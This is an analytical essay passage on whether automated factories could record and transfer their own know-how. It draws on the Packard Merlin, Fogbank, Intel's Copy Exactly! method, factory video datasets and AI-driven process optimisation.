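### Would a machine-run factory document itself?

People who argue that a self-copying industry needs no reverse engineering have a good reply to this. In a factory run by machines, every movement begins as a command, and the control system can store each command with its settings and sensor readings. Any slowing of the hob would be in the log. The know-how would then be recorded as it arose, and the next factory could start from that record.

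A machine's log would fill several of these gaps. It does not go out of date as a drawing does, and it includes the failures. Collins (2001) recommended in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* that scientists report how many attempts a result had taken, because anyone who expects a quick success may give up too soon. Scientific papers rarely include this number, but a machine's log would record it automatically.

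That paper also describes a case that tests the reply. Physicists in Moscow had measured how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating once set in motion, which matters for the mirrors in gravitational-wave detectors. For about 20 years, Western laboratories could not get more than about an eighth of the best Russian value. A group at Glasgow succeeded in 1999, after its members visited Moscow and a Russian colleague worked with them twice in Glasgow.

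The experimenters hung the crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber and had to keep the thread from damping the crystal's vibration. A detailed log would have given the Glasgow group some of what it needed. The Russian experimenter used a very short thread, but readers could easily take the diagram of a short suspension in the Moscow physicists' book for a rough sketch. A log would have included the length in millimetres. The group would also have learned from it that he did most runs at a poorer vacuum, which halved the pumping time, and that he kept adjusting the clamp for days after others would have accepted the result.

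The grease on the thread was harder to record. A little grease reduced friction between thread and crystal, and the Russian sometimes applied it by drawing the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. At Glasgow this worked with some people's skin and not with others', so the group began to note whose grease was on each thread. From these notes they knew which colleague to ask, but not what was different about that person's grease, because nobody had measured it. They also had to judge the right amount by eye.

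If a camera above the bench had recorded everything, an investigator could have found the gesture later. But the video would also contain thousands of other gestures, and a camera doesn't measure the chemistry of skin. In the gear factory, the equivalent might be a residue from the washing fluid that changes how the mandrel grips. If no sensor detects the residue, the log will show only that some batches turned out worse.

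Logs are also poor evidence of causes. Suppose a controller slows the hob whenever the room warms up, and the teeth come out more accurate. The slower speed may be responsible, or the cutting oil may flow better when warm. The logs can't separate the two, so someone has to run the hob at full speed in a warm room to find out. The controller could also log its reasons, but those may be wrong. The inventors of the TEA laser added trigger wires to disturb an electric field that they thought was too even. The discharge improved, but they then discovered that the wires worked in a different way.

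A condition that never changes is even harder to notice. If the factory has always bought steel from one mill, its log contains no evidence of how another mill's steel would behave. The first shipment from a new mill would be an experiment, even if nobody planned it.

None of this matters much if the second factory can reproduce the conditions of the first, because it can then repeat settings that nobody understands, as von Neumann's copier does. If a neural network has learned to seat the cup by touch, engineers can likewise copy its file to another robot without being able to state the rule it follows. People can't copy their skills this way, and Polanyi, as LSE quotes him, wrote that an art nobody practises for a generation is lost altogether. A stored network would survive a generation without use, though it might need retraining on a robot whose motors and touch sensors differ from the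 original's.

LSE also discusses the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument that if a machine can do what a skilled person does, its program can be put into English, which tells us the rules the person follows. LSE objects that the machine may work differently from the person. A factory owner can ignore that dispute, because once a robot seats cups correctly, the factory no longer needs the operator's method.

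More importantly, the reply describes factories that hardly exist yet. Policy Gradients' *The Manufacturing of the Future Won't Be Human-Shaped* mentions FANUC's plants, where robots assemble robots with little supervision, and Xiaomi's automated phone factories. Their robots repeat the same motions, and people have to reprogram them whenever the process changes. Policy Gradients adds that people still manage the factory floor in even the most automated industries. A log from such a plant would cover steady production well, but it might contain little about how the staff got a new product to work, which is probably what the builder of another plant most needs to know.

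The first machine-run gear factory would also start with recipes, fixtures and cutters that came from a factory run by people. Its log would begin on the day the machines took over, and would not include the reason for the extra hour of tempering. It also would not cover the steel mill or the toolmaker unless they shared their logs. Later factories could inherit a much fuller record. Dismissing the operators at the first factories would be risky until the machines had made good gears for some time, including with a new batch of steel and a new set of hobs.

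## What happened when copiers had the drawings

Nobody has yet copied a machine-run factory from its own logs. The nearest evidence comes from producers who had the designer's drawings, or their own old instructions, and had to make the same product in a new plant. Tupolev worked mainly from the finished product, so the time and money these producers still spent are a better guide than his project to what a factory would need to copy itself.

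### Packard and the Merlin engine

The Merlin was the Rolls-Royce aircraft engine that powered the Spitfire. In the spring of 1940, the American government looked for a car maker to build it in the United States. *Packard Builds the Rolls-Royce Merlin* (McCutcheon, 2026) uses US Army files to trace the search. Three firms considered the job within about six weeks, and they did not all start with the same information.

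Chrysler's engineers examined a Merlin engine that the Army had uncrated for them in Ohio, apparently without the manufacturing drawings. The company's president, K. T. Keller, then wrote to the Treasury that designing a new engine would be quicker than producing the Merlin. Chrysler began work on a new engine, but it never reached mass production. Keller may still have been right that copying the Merlin would be hard for Chrysler, which was new to aircraft engines.

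Ford came next, and it did receive drawings. It estimated that tools would cost $23 million on top of $43.5 million for 3,000 engines, though Army officers reported that both figures were guesses. Ford would guarantee only that its engines matched the drawings. Colonel Oliver Echols, who handled the matter for the Army, saw that if anybody changed a part, the Army would become responsible for how the engine performed. He also did not know what tests the engine had to pass in Britain, or whether it had passed them, and the drawings did not show him how to judge whether a finished engine was good enough.

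Ford then refused to build engines for Britain. On 26 June 1940 a government adviser told Ford to give Packard, a maker of luxury cars, all the drawings and specifications, the sample engine and any data Ford had compiled. Packard therefore started with almost everything a copier could want. Rolls-Royce was still building Merlins in Britain, and its American representative joined the talks with parts suppliers.

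The main thing missing was a fit with American industry. The Army wanted to use American propellers but found that one maker's governor, which controls the blade angle, would not fit a similar Merlin. McCutcheon recounts that studs on Packard's early mounting for American generators got in the way of the largest model. A standard American starter motor would have saved money but required too many other changes to the engine. Packard kept the Rolls-Royce drive for the vacuum pump so that the engine would still suit British aircraft. The Americans also added a production step that Rolls-Royce did not use, inspecting stressed steel parts magnetically for cracks.

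Packard also had to convert the drawings. British and American draughtsmen arranged the views of a part differently, so an American machinist could misread a British sheet. Engineers were also adapting the design itself to "American workmanship, experience, metals and machinery", according to the label on a Detroit Public Library photograph, *Engineers designing facility to build Packard Rolls-Royce Merlin XX engines*.

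A well-known story of the redrawing is probably about another firm, Ford. *Spitfire/Hurricane etc and drop tanks*, a thread on a pilots' forum, retells it from the memoir of the Rolls-Royce engineer Stanley Hooker. When Ford prepared to build Merlins, its staff told Rolls-Royce that they could not work to the drawings. Rolls-Royce assumed that the tolerances were too fine for a car maker. Ford replied that they were far too wide for the parts to fit together, so it redrew everything. The story is second-hand, but it makes sense if Rolls-Royce relied on skilled fitters to select and adjust parts. Mass production did not use such fitters, so the drawings had to specify tighter tolerances.

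The label on Detroit Public Library's photograph *Packard engineers checking a Packard Rolls-Royce Merlin XX engine* dates the start of production to 2 August 1941, just over thirteen months after Ford received the order to hand over the drawings. The description of the photograph's series gives forty weeks "from blue print to production", so the forty weeks would have started in late October 1940, after months of talks about specifications. McCutcheon places the engine's entry into production and service later, in the first half of 1942. One source may be counting from the first engines and the other from steady output. Packard went on to build more than 55,000 of the engines.

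Packard was preparing for mass production and spent much of its 13 months on the plant, so comparing that time with the 20 months Tupolev needed to complete a whole bomber without Boeing's help understates the value of having the drawings. Packard planned three new factories with 553,171 square feet of floor and took another 500,000 from its existing works, according to Detroit Public Library's *Plan for Packard factory to build Rolls-Royce Merlin XX engines*. Britain was willing to pay for the new plant and supply machine tools, according to *Packard-Built Merlins* (1943) in the trade magazine Aircraft Production.

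Packard took more than a year to start production even though it had the drawings. However, it needed buildings and tools, which a factory copying itself would need too. Such a factory would not need to redraw the design, as Packard did, but much of that work took place during construction. The label on Detroit Public Library's *Men working at drafting tables for production of Packard Rolls-Royce Merlin XX* describes draughtsmen adapting the design through the winter "while factories grew". The drawings may therefore have removed most of the delay that reverse engineering would have caused.

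In *Technology transfer by multinational firms*, Teece (1977) separated the cost of transferring a technology from the cost of the plant for 26 international projects. He measured the value of the resources that firms used to move a manufacturing technology successfully from plants in one country to plants in another. In Packard's case, this would include the time engineers spent on specifications and redrawing, but not the million square feet of factory.

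Self-copying would have to reduce this cost. Common ownership may help. The harder a technique is to write down and teach, the more likely multinational firms are to transfer it to a wholly owned subsidiary rather than to an outsider.

### Fogbank: a process without its plant

Packard could ask Rolls-Royce when a drawing was unclear, but the US government had much less help when it tried to remake its own material, Fogbank. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in some American nuclear warheads, including the W76, which submarines carry. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 that required new Fogbank.

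According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the agency had kept few records from production in the 1980s. Almost all the staff who understood the work had retired or left, and the old plant was gone except for a pilot line that could make small amounts.

NNSA recognised the danger from the start. It planned to build a new plant at its Y-12 works in Tennessee early enough to leave two years for relearning the process. Meanwhile, staff would practise on the pilot line and the agency would consider a substitute material. The pilot work started in 2000, but lost its funding to other warhead programmes after 2003 and resumed only in 2004. The new plant opened about a year late because the contractor had underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments, and had disagreed with NNSA about safety rules.

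In March 2007 NNSA found problems in the final batches. An emergency effort called Code Blue failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008.

TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, citing a 2009 article in a journal of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, reports that staff reconstructed the process for making Fogbank from historical records and ran it in a plant built to modern health and safety requirements. The new Fogbank was purer than the original, but the warhead needed the original level of impurity to work as intended, so staff had to revise the process to make the material less pure.

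Chemists would not normally write an instruction to preserve an impurity unless they knew it was useful. Nobody needed to know that as long as the old plant kept producing the same impurity. The new plant changed a condition that had always been constant, in a way that would ordinarily have counted as an improvement.

In answers reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA said it had never forgotten how to make Fogbank, although the departure of experienced staff had complicated the work. It also said the new material was at least as good as the old. GAO and NNSA may disagree less than they seem to, because NNSA could have kept the recipe without having any record of which features of the old plant it depended on.

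The cost of the lost knowledge was also smaller than the $69 million usually cited. GAO attributes $22 million of that to resolving the production problems. Another $23 million went to a substitute material, and $24 million went to keeping an assembly plant in Texas ready while it waited for parts.

About eight years passed between NNSA's decision to make Fogbank again and the first good material, but the agency spent only about two of them relearning the process on the new equipment. The new plant opened around March 2006, and NNSA reported successful production from spring 2008. The agency had originally allowed about two years for this stage. GAO notes that the delay in opening the plant was almost exactly as long as the delay in the warhead programme. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that poor planning and management contributed at least as much to the trouble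 as a lack of trained people.

The Fogbank case is a poor guide to ordinary factories because the United States no longer tests nuclear weapons by exploding them, so nobody could put new Fogbank in a warhead and see if it worked. A gear maker could run a substitute on a test rig for a few weeks. The lack of explosive tests was also one reason NNSA dropped the substitute for Fogbank in 2000. Its computer models could not show conclusively that the material would behave like Fogbank, and the Navy wanted a material with a record in past tests. The agency was also confident that it could make Fogbank because it had done so before. By 2007 the models had improved enough for NNSA to try a substitute again.

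NASA's F-1 engine, which powered the first stage of the Saturn V Moon rocket, shows that an owner may need to reverse engineer its own product. Design documents survived, but they did not show the adjustments that workers made by hand during assembly. NASA engineers took a stored engine apart, scanned its components to make computer models, and in 2013 test-fired its gas generator, which drives the pumps. Inspection was useful because a weld or a filed edge remains visible in the metal, whereas the Fogbank staff had to recover the conditions of a chemical process. NASA's engineers were studying the design and did not restart production, so there is no production time to compare with the other cases.

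### Intel's Copy Exactly! method

The Fogbank staff changed something they had no reason to think was important. The chip maker Intel has a method for preventing such changes.

A chip goes through hundreds of processing steps, which engineers tune at a development plant before Intel transfers the process to high-volume plants. McDonald, of Intel, explains in *The Evolution of Intel's Copy EXACTLY! Technology Transfer Method* that the company's earlier transfers allowed many changes, sometimes including a switch to another size of wafer, the silicon disc on which a plant makes chips. Engineers could still trace an unexpected result to its cause because the process had few enough variables. Transfers became more complicated with the generation of chips whose smallest features measured about one micrometre, and engineers had to check each step against a target or a set of limits.

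In *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output*, Gasser (1998) reviewed Intel's experience with that generation and concluded that uncontrolled engineering innovation could limit output. Each local improvement might have been sensible, but it made the new plant differ from the one where engineers had learned to run the process.

Copy Exactly! forbids most of these differences. In its technical journal, Intel (1998) lists process flows, equipment, suppliers, plumbing, clean rooms and training methods among the things it copies from the development plant. In STVP's *Copy Exactly* (2024), a talk published by a Stanford University programme, an Intel executive adds paint, floor tiles and air conditioning. He recalls that when he proposed the idea, he agreed to let the 21 people at the meeting vote, but told them he had 22 votes, enough to outvote everyone else.

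The method works without a theory of the process. Suppose that the yield, the share of chips that work, depends on *n* conditions:

*y* = *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *xₙ*)

Even if nobody knows how a plant's conditions determine its yield, a second plant with the same conditions should get the same yield. Engineers can therefore copy a pipe or a wall coating without first working out whether it affects the yield. Paint might, because its vapour can contaminate a wafer. Stalin's ban on changes to the B-29 followed similar reasoning, but Tupolev's engineers could not see the plant that made the bomber.

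Identical plants also make faults easier to find. If a new plant differs from the original in one respect and its yield falls, engineers know what to check first. With ten differences, they have ten possible causes and another 45 possible pairs, since two changes that are harmless separately may do damage together. They can narrow the search by taking the same measurement in both plants after each step. If a film first comes out too thick at step 40, the cause is probably at or before that step.

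However, engineers can copy only the conditions they know about or happen to reproduce along with everything else. The new plant may have different water, or its staff may have habits that nobody has noticed. The original plant therefore has to keep running during the transfer so that engineers can go back and measure anything they left out. People who have worked there can also recognise differences missing from the specification, much as visitors to a working TEA laser noticed how its builders had mounted the capacitor.

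Suppliers have to cooperate as well. According to WikiChip, a supplier submits the first example of a part for Intel's approval and may not modify it afterward, and yearly audits check that nothing has changed. This can be inconvenient for an equipment maker that wants to sell an improved model. If the maker stops producing the old model, the next plant cannot be an exact copy, and the plant's engineers must find out whether the improvement affects the process.

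Intel also gives up some local improvements. The executive in STVP's talk says the rule annoys many employees, who want to adjust the controls to get the best results from their own plant. An AI system running every plant could avoid that dispute and could make a successful adjustment everywhere at once. But it would still have to avoid tuning each plant separately to keep them comparable.

The evidence that the method works comes mostly from Intel. Gasser, who worked there, reports that the method raised output over three later generations of chips, with features of 0.5, 0.35 and 0.25 micrometres. This is encouraging, but equipment and experience presumably changed between generations too, and Intel kept no plants on the old rules for comparison. Chip History's *Craig Barrett* summarises an interview in which Barrett, then Intel's chairman, called the method essential to the company's manufacturing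 recovery from the mid-1980s. He also valued it as insurance, because each plant could stand in for another better than an outside manufacturer could.

The method may be useful beyond chips. Gray (2001), in *Application of the Copy Exact Methodology to Systems Implementation*, argues that manufacturers could use it to introduce common systems at several sites, though sharing good practice between business units takes careful coordination. An industry with cheaper products and looser tolerances might find that much copying more trouble than it is worth, since its plants may not need suppliers to match details such as paint.

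### What the original plant can provide

The three production cases differ in how much help the new plant could get from the original.

| Case | Original plant running? | Its people available? | Same equipment for sale? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packard's Merlin | Yes, in Britain | Yes, through Rolls-Royce | Partly, but Packard adapted the engine to American machinery and accessories | First engines after about 13 months, then large-scale production |
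| Fogbank | No, except for a pilot line | Very few | The old plant was gone, and its replacement had to meet modern rules | Unusable batches, then good material about two years after the new plant opened |
| Intel's chips | Yes | Yes | Yes, by agreement with suppliers | Higher output over three generations, by Intel's account |

Intel had all three kinds of help and the Fogbank staff had almost none, so these two cases cannot show which kind matters most. Packard's case is more informative about equipment. Packard had a working original and people to consult, and much of its extra effort went into adapting the engine to other machinery and accessories. The drawings helped with this, but Packard still had to resolve mismatches such as an American generator that did not fit a British mounting.

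The Fogbank case suggests that a running plant can be more useful to copiers than its staff. If nobody in the 1980s knew that the impurity mattered, the retired workers could not have warned their successors about it. But engineers could have taken samples from a running plant at every stage and compared them with their own. Intel's method relies on the same kind of comparison. The staff matter more when they know something that the copiers don't know to ask about, as with the laser builders.

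These cases are good evidence of how copying can fail or succeed, but they provide little evidence of how often either happens, and no average cost for copying a plant. Fogbank became famous because it went wrong, and GAO examined it while looking into how well the government managed two warhead programmes. Auditors and journalists have no reason to examine a chemical firm that reopens an old line without difficulty. Copy Exactly! has the opposite bias, since Intel was promoting a success, and Packard had the backing of two governments in wartime.

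Teece's study is better suited to estimating typical costs because it covers 26 projects. But it includes only firms that agreed to take part, and the technology is now half a century old. Those transfers also required each new workforce to learn the process, an expense that copying software should greatly reduce. An AI system would still have to calibrate each plant's instruments and find out why its first batches differed.

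Some transfer costs also arise only once. After Packard had redrawn the Merlin for American production, it could use those drawings for another American factory. If adapting a design costs *C* and copying each plant costs *c*, the average over *n* plants is

*C*/*n* + *c*

If the adaptation costs half as much as a plant, for example, it adds only 5 per cent of a plant's cost to each of ten copies. Exact copying reduces *C* further but leaves some of *c*, because engineers must check every new plant against an older one. An industry that doubles every year would always have one existing plant to measure for each new one. It might still run out of experienced people, unless AI systems had already learned their work.

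An incumbent expanding its own plants would therefore start closer to Intel's position than to NNSA's, as long as it does not dismiss its staff or close the original line too early. Matching the original equipment is harder at that pace. A bearing maker that cannot get enough of its usual grinding machine may have to use another model and adapt its process, much as Packard adapted the Merlin.

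## How AI systems could recover missing know-how

A builder that copies its own plant can fill gaps in its records in ways that Tupolev, who had only finished aircraft to study, could not. For example, the owner of a gear factory can watch a cup go through the furnace, ask the operator why she left one corner of the furnace empty, and fill that corner in the next batch to see whether the cups warp.

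A gear factory may temper its steel for an extra hour whose purpose nobody remembers. An outsider who bought the gear could cut it open and measure its hardness, but could not tell from the steel whether the hour was necessary. The owner can temper half a batch as usual and the other half for an hour less, then bend both on a test rig. If the second half lasts as long, the next plant can drop the hour. At 4,000 bends a minute, a gear cup needs about 17 days to reach 100 million bends. An AI system could run a hundred rigs at once, but each test would still take 17 days.

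### Reading the records and adding sensors

The easiest place to start is the factory's existing records: drawings, machine programs, maintenance reports, emails and orders to suppliers. A language model can read all of them and look for discrepancies. If the stored program runs the hob at one speed and the controller's log shows another, one of them is out of date, and the change may coincide with an email about a new cutting oil. Sometimes this is enough to correct the file, but more often it raises a question that someone on the staff has to answer.

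Some records are too long for people to use easily. *VPEvolve* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the recipes that chip makers use to correct lithography masks, the stencils through which light prints a circuit on silicon. Light distorts small shapes, so software alters the mask to compensate, and engineers add a local rule wherever the print still comes out wrong. A recipe can grow to tens of thousands of lines, and the reasons for its rules are scattered among engineers, code and logs. An AI system could match each rule to the fault that came just before it. But where nobody wrote down a reason, the system may invent a plausible one, so the owner should treat its explanations as guesses to test.

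Sensors can capture facts that are missing from the files. Binder classes about 8 per cent of the tasks a self-copying economy would need as perceptual, meaning that someone reads an instrument, measures a part or judges something by eye. He would put sensors in most of those places and have AI systems interpret the readings. In the gear factory, engineers could attach a vibration sensor to the hobbing machine and record each time the operator replaces a worn hob. After enough replacements, a model could learn which vibrations precede them and signal when the next one is due. The model would fail if the operator was responding to something else, such as the smell of hot oil.

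Manufacturers are already moving in this direction. The Economist describes a Hitachi software platform that takes in data from sensors and cameras across a factory and can alter operations in response. Siemens has agreed with German machine makers to pool anonymised data from their equipment and train AI models on it. Pooling could help reveal the effects of conditions that never vary within one plant. For example, a gear maker that buys all its steel from one mill may learn from other firms' logs how another mill's steel behaves, if the anonymised data still names each mill.

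### Filming and questioning the staff

Forethought proposes equipping factory workers with cameras and microphones so that an AI system can raise their productivity by advising them as they work. It cites studies in which the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and suggests that AI direction could bring most people close to the best. It very roughly estimates that this, together with better-run firms and more people in manual jobs, would raise physical output tenfold before robots take over the work.

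The same recordings would also capture know-how, though Forethought does not propose them for that. They would show how the fastest operator seats a cup and how her colleagues' methods differ. Since the AI system is also giving the advice, it could ask some of the colleagues to try her method and see whether their cups improve. The people who have the know-how are also still there at that stage.

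Workers may not want to share their know-how. An operator who thinks camera footage will be used to train her replacement has a good reason to withhold her best techniques, much as the rival laser laboratories did. An owner might learn more by paying for useful disclosures or guaranteeing jobs than by making everybody wear a camera.

Companies have begun to film manual work on a large scale, mainly to train robots. Build AI's *Egocentric-10K*, released in 2025, contains 10,000 hours of video from head-mounted cameras in 85 factories. It averages 4.68 hours per worker, which implies about 2,100 workers. Voxel51's *egocentric 10k subset*, which repackages the footage from one of the factories, describes that footage as recorded during normal work. Build AI's later *Egocentric-100K* has about ten times as many hours, but at a much lower resolution.

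These videos are a poor record of any particular factory's know-how. Suppose a machine develops a certain fault once in 160 working hours, or about once a month. The chance of catching it in 4.68 hours of filming is about 3 per cent. The collection as a whole must contain many faults, but few from any one machine. Egocentric-10K has no sound, so nobody could learn from it how a worn hob sounds. The data attached to each clip identify the factory and the worker but don't record what the worker was making or whether the part passed inspection.

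Another collection shows that preparing video for robots can remove what a factory would most want to keep, the record of how workers diagnose problems. For *HubEgo-100K*, Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues (2026) gathered 10,124 hours of video from 12,227 people, mostly at work, in trades from bricklaying to watch repair. Only 5.4 per cent of the hours show manufacturing and assembly. To protect privacy, the team removed the sound and cut out faces, documents and screens. Its software also kept only the stretches in which the person's hands were doing the named task. This is sensible for teaching a robot to move. But an operator who stops, listens, checks the display and asks a colleague is probably diagnosing a problem, and this process would discard most of that.

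An owner filming its own production line could keep those moments, if the law allows it and the workers consent. It could also film the same person for months and link each recording to the machine's log and the inspection results.

Film shows what people do, but somebody has to ask them why. An interviewer who starts with a general question tends to get the official procedure. An AI system with the recording can ask an operator about a particular moment, such as why she took a cup off the mandrel and seated it again. It can do this for every shift, at little cost, and compare different operators' answers. Recording experts while they teach should also help, since a learner's mistakes prompt explanations that an expert working alone has no reason to give. *IndEgo* (2025), a collection of 197 hours of first-person industrial video, includes pairs of people working as teacher and student.

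Interviews can mislead because people give confident but wrong explanations, as the inventors of the TEA laser did about their trigger wires. When an operator can't explain what she feels, the owner can test her skill instead. Engineers could hand her fifty cups, ten with a tiny metal chip hidden in the bore, and ask her which ones seat badly. If she finds most of the ten, she is detecting something real. The engineers can then try different sensors until one finds the same cups, and put that sensor in the next factory.

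### Learning to do the job from recordings

Recordings can also train a robot directly. In imitation learning, a model learns to predict a demonstrator's next movement from camera images and the robot's current position. The demonstrator usually steers the robot by remote control, which gives exact data on each movement but is slow and expensive. Video of people at work is cheaper but contains no robot commands, so researchers have to infer the movements.

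In *Zeva-Ego*, Huang, Ding and colleagues (2026) used about 10,000 hours of video from several collections, including 4,439 hours from Egocentric-10K. They trained an encoder on examples with known movements, then used it to estimate the movement between pairs of frames in the unlabelled video. Where a collection tracked people's hands, they converted each hand into an imaginary gripper, with the thumb as one jaw and the four fingers as the other.

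The team tested the resulting model on RoboTwin, a set of 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots, such as stacking blocks and handing over objects. The extra video raised the model's success rate from 63.8 to 75.3 per cent, about the same as after 2,000 hours of robot demonstrations (74.7 per cent). Four or five hours of video therefore improved the model roughly as much as one hour of demonstrations.

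Other results are more favourable to video. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) compared equal amounts of first-person video and robot data on RoboTwin. Robot data had a small advantage in some tests at 100 hours, but video did better from 500 to 5,000 hours. *HumanScale* (2026) tested two versions of its model on a real two-armed robot, which had to place a cup on a coaster, sort fruit and vegetables, and stamp. Both versions received the same robot demonstrations, but only one had first trained on first-person video. That version succeeded 92.5 per cent of the time, against 40 per cent for the other. With unfamiliar objects, the figures were 90 per cent and zero.

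Training a robot on a single task may not take thousands of hours of video. *EgoKit* (2026) tested HumanEgo, a method that learns from minutes of video by reducing it to the path of the hand and a few points on each object. A simulated arm controlled by an already trained HumanEgo model put a loaf on a plate in 47 of 61 layouts. If the results held for harder work, an owner could film an expert doing one operation and train a robot on it the same week.

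More video isn't always better, though. Amirian and colleagues review an experiment in which Long and colleagues (2026) added 3,976 hours of everyday first-person video to a robot's training data. The robot did slightly worse than without it. When they kept only the 975 hours with a steady camera and visible hands, it did slightly better, but the differences were only one or two percentage points. The review also covers work by Mandlekar and colleagues (2021), in which 200 demonstrations from one experienced operator produced a more successful robot than 300 from six operators of mixed ability. A factory that wants to preserve its best operator's technique should probably not mix that operator's demonstrations with other people's.

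These experiments show that watching people makes robots better at handling objects in general. None of the tests required the judgement of a skilled factory worker, so they don't show that a robot can acquire it this way. Converting a tracked hand into an imaginary gripper also discards most of what an operator's fingers do, and none of the video records how hard the operator presses.

A model also learns a demonstrator's bad habits, and copying the model to other robots spreads those habits, so the owner still has to measure the parts the robots make.

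### Binder's argument and the problem of touch

Binder expects AI systems to overcome most of these limits. His argument concerns AGI, which for this purpose he defines as an AI that can do essentially all the work people now do remotely. Much of that work depends on know-how that nobody has written down. New engineers and managers pick it up from colleagues and from their own mistakes, and an AI that replaced them would have to do the same. Binder argues that such a system must therefore already be good at acquiring tacit knowledge, and could apply that ability to physical trades too. It would also have an advantage over people, because many instances might train in parallel, if that proves feasible, and the owner could copy whatever one of them had learned.

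In a footnote, he doubts that the text and video used to train AI are missing as much know-how as his opponents suppose, but he leaves that as "an argument for another day." Public collections of factory video don't settle the question, since they lack sound, force data and most of the context. His main argument doesn't depend on it, because an AI that learns as well as a new employee can start without the know-how and pick it up on the job.

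The argument is weakest where it moves from remote work to physical work. A remote worker's unwritten knowledge reaches her through text, pictures and speech, all of which an AI can receive. But an operator who seats a cup by touch gets some of her information through her fingertips, and even an AI that is very good at learning can't learn from that information unless a sensor records it.

Binder reports a stronger form of this objection from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Brooks argues that no robot hand has yet shown much general dexterity and that today's humanoid robots won't learn it. Human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch, with about 17,000 receptors in the skin of the hand, and current methods aren't designed to reproduce that sense.

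Binder agrees that robots can't match the human hand but thinks most production doesn't require them to. People with numbed fingertips become clumsy but can still lift a brimming glass, and others farm and weld with artificial arms that end in a simple split hook. A factory can also build the sensing into a specialised machine. An automatic screwdriver, for example, detects a crossed thread from changes in the turning force. He concedes that today's grippers have almost no sense of touch, and that automation may lag longest in work done by feel, such as joining connectors behind a panel.

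Binder's reply is fairly convincing for a factory that only needs to make good parts. A robot doesn't have to feel whether a cup has seated properly if an instrument can measure how much the cup wobbles as it spins. The reply is less helpful for recovering know-how from people. If an operator decides when to change the washing fluid by feeling for grit, the owner needs a sensor that detects the grit while she is still there to show when it matters. After she leaves, engineers may not know there was anything to measure. An owner who expects to automate a plant in five years therefore has a reason to buy force-sensing gloves and microphones now.

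### Controlled experiments

Records, films and interviews give the owner a list of things that might matter, and experiments are the best way to find out which do. The logs could not separate the effects of hob speed and room temperature, so engineers could start with four test batches, one at each speed in a cool room and one at each speed in a warm room.

Trying every combination of ten settings with two values each takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, runs, and each additional two-value setting doubles that number. Engineers can estimate the separate effect of each of the ten settings with a standard plan of twelve runs, but only if the settings don't much alter one another's effects, and in chemical processes they often do.

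When each trial is expensive, an algorithm can use the results so far to choose the next one. Bayesian optimisation does this by fitting a statistical model to those results. The model predicts the outcome of any untried combination and how uncertain that prediction is, and the algorithm uses both to pick the most promising trial.

*Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known test of this approach against experienced engineers, though it is already old by the field's standards. The team, at the chip-equipment maker Lam Research, set up a game in which players had to find a recipe, or group of settings, for etching a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide with plasma. A simulator showed the result of each recipe. Players paid $1,000 per recipe and another $1,000 per batch of recipes, and a random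 recipe had a 0.003 per cent chance of meeting the target.

Six process engineers with PhDs took part, three with more than seven years' experience and three with less than one. The best engineer reached the target for $105,000, enough for 84 recipes at the engineers' average of four per batch. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the juniors for the same progress. That difference is a rough estimate of what it cost the juniors to lack know-how they had not yet acquired, despite their doctorates.

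Three Bayesian algorithms, which started with no knowledge of etching, then made 100 attempts each. Only 13 of the 300 attempts beat the best engineer. The researchers let one of the unsuccessful attempts continue, and it reached the target at a cost of $739,000. Submitting one recipe at a time put the algorithms at some disadvantage, because each recipe cost $2,000, compared with an average of $1,250 for the engineers. But this can't account for a sevenfold difference in total cost.

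The cheapest method was to have the expert start and an algorithm finish. The expert supplied his early results and narrowed the range of settings, which raised the odds of a random success about ninetyfold. With the best algorithm and the best handover point, the median cost fell to $52,000. Handing over earlier gave the algorithm too little information, while handing over later meant paying for expert trials that cost more than they were worth.

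This is encouraging for an owner copying its own plant, because the plant's logs already contain the early results. Kanarik and colleagues suggest that algorithms may have more of an advantage where a process only needs retuning, for instance after a move to another machine. A second factory would need a lot of retuning. However, the game was a simulation, and according to the abstract of a later talk, *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*, the virtual environment is "not precisely predictive".

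Since then, researchers have looked for ways to replace the expert's contribution. *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (2025) claims that its method needs only five rounds of trials, against at least 20 for Lam's and 84 for a senior engineer. The last two figures come from Lam's study, so the comparison is indirect.

Language models can supply some of the missing background because their training data covers the chemistry. Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, gave OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 control of a simulated reactor for atomic layer deposition, which builds a film one thin layer at a time. Two gases enter in turn, and each layer stops growing once a gas has covered the surface. The agent had to work out how long to admit each gas without any data on the process.

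The agent reported success in all but one of 200 runs, usually after 5 to 26 trial depositions. But with the slowest process and a starting guess far below the right times, the GPT-5 agent stopped too early, at settings that on average gave 14 per cent less growth than a full layer. Its answers also varied a good deal from run to run. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. Even so, a factory should check the finished film rather than rely on an agent's report.

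Li and colleagues built an agent that adjusts the mask recipes described earlier and records what it learns in a "Skill Bank". Each entry links a change to the conditions in which it worked and the trials that support or contradict it. On 20 small chip layouts, with ten trials for each, the system reduced the average worst error in the position of a printed edge from 20.2 to 10.5 nanometres. Bayesian optimisation, which could adjust only the general settings, reduced it only to 19.8. Six other language-model agents, which could edit recipes in the same way as Li's, ended with errors between 17.1 and 19.0.

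The Skill Bank accounts for only part of the gain. Freezing the stored experience raised the final error from 5.4 to 8.1 nanometres on one type of layer but made little difference on the other. The team also simulated the printing and ran each layout only once. For copying a factory, the record may be more valuable than the reduction in error, because it preserves the reason and evidence for each rule, so engineers at the next plant can tell when a rule no longer applies.

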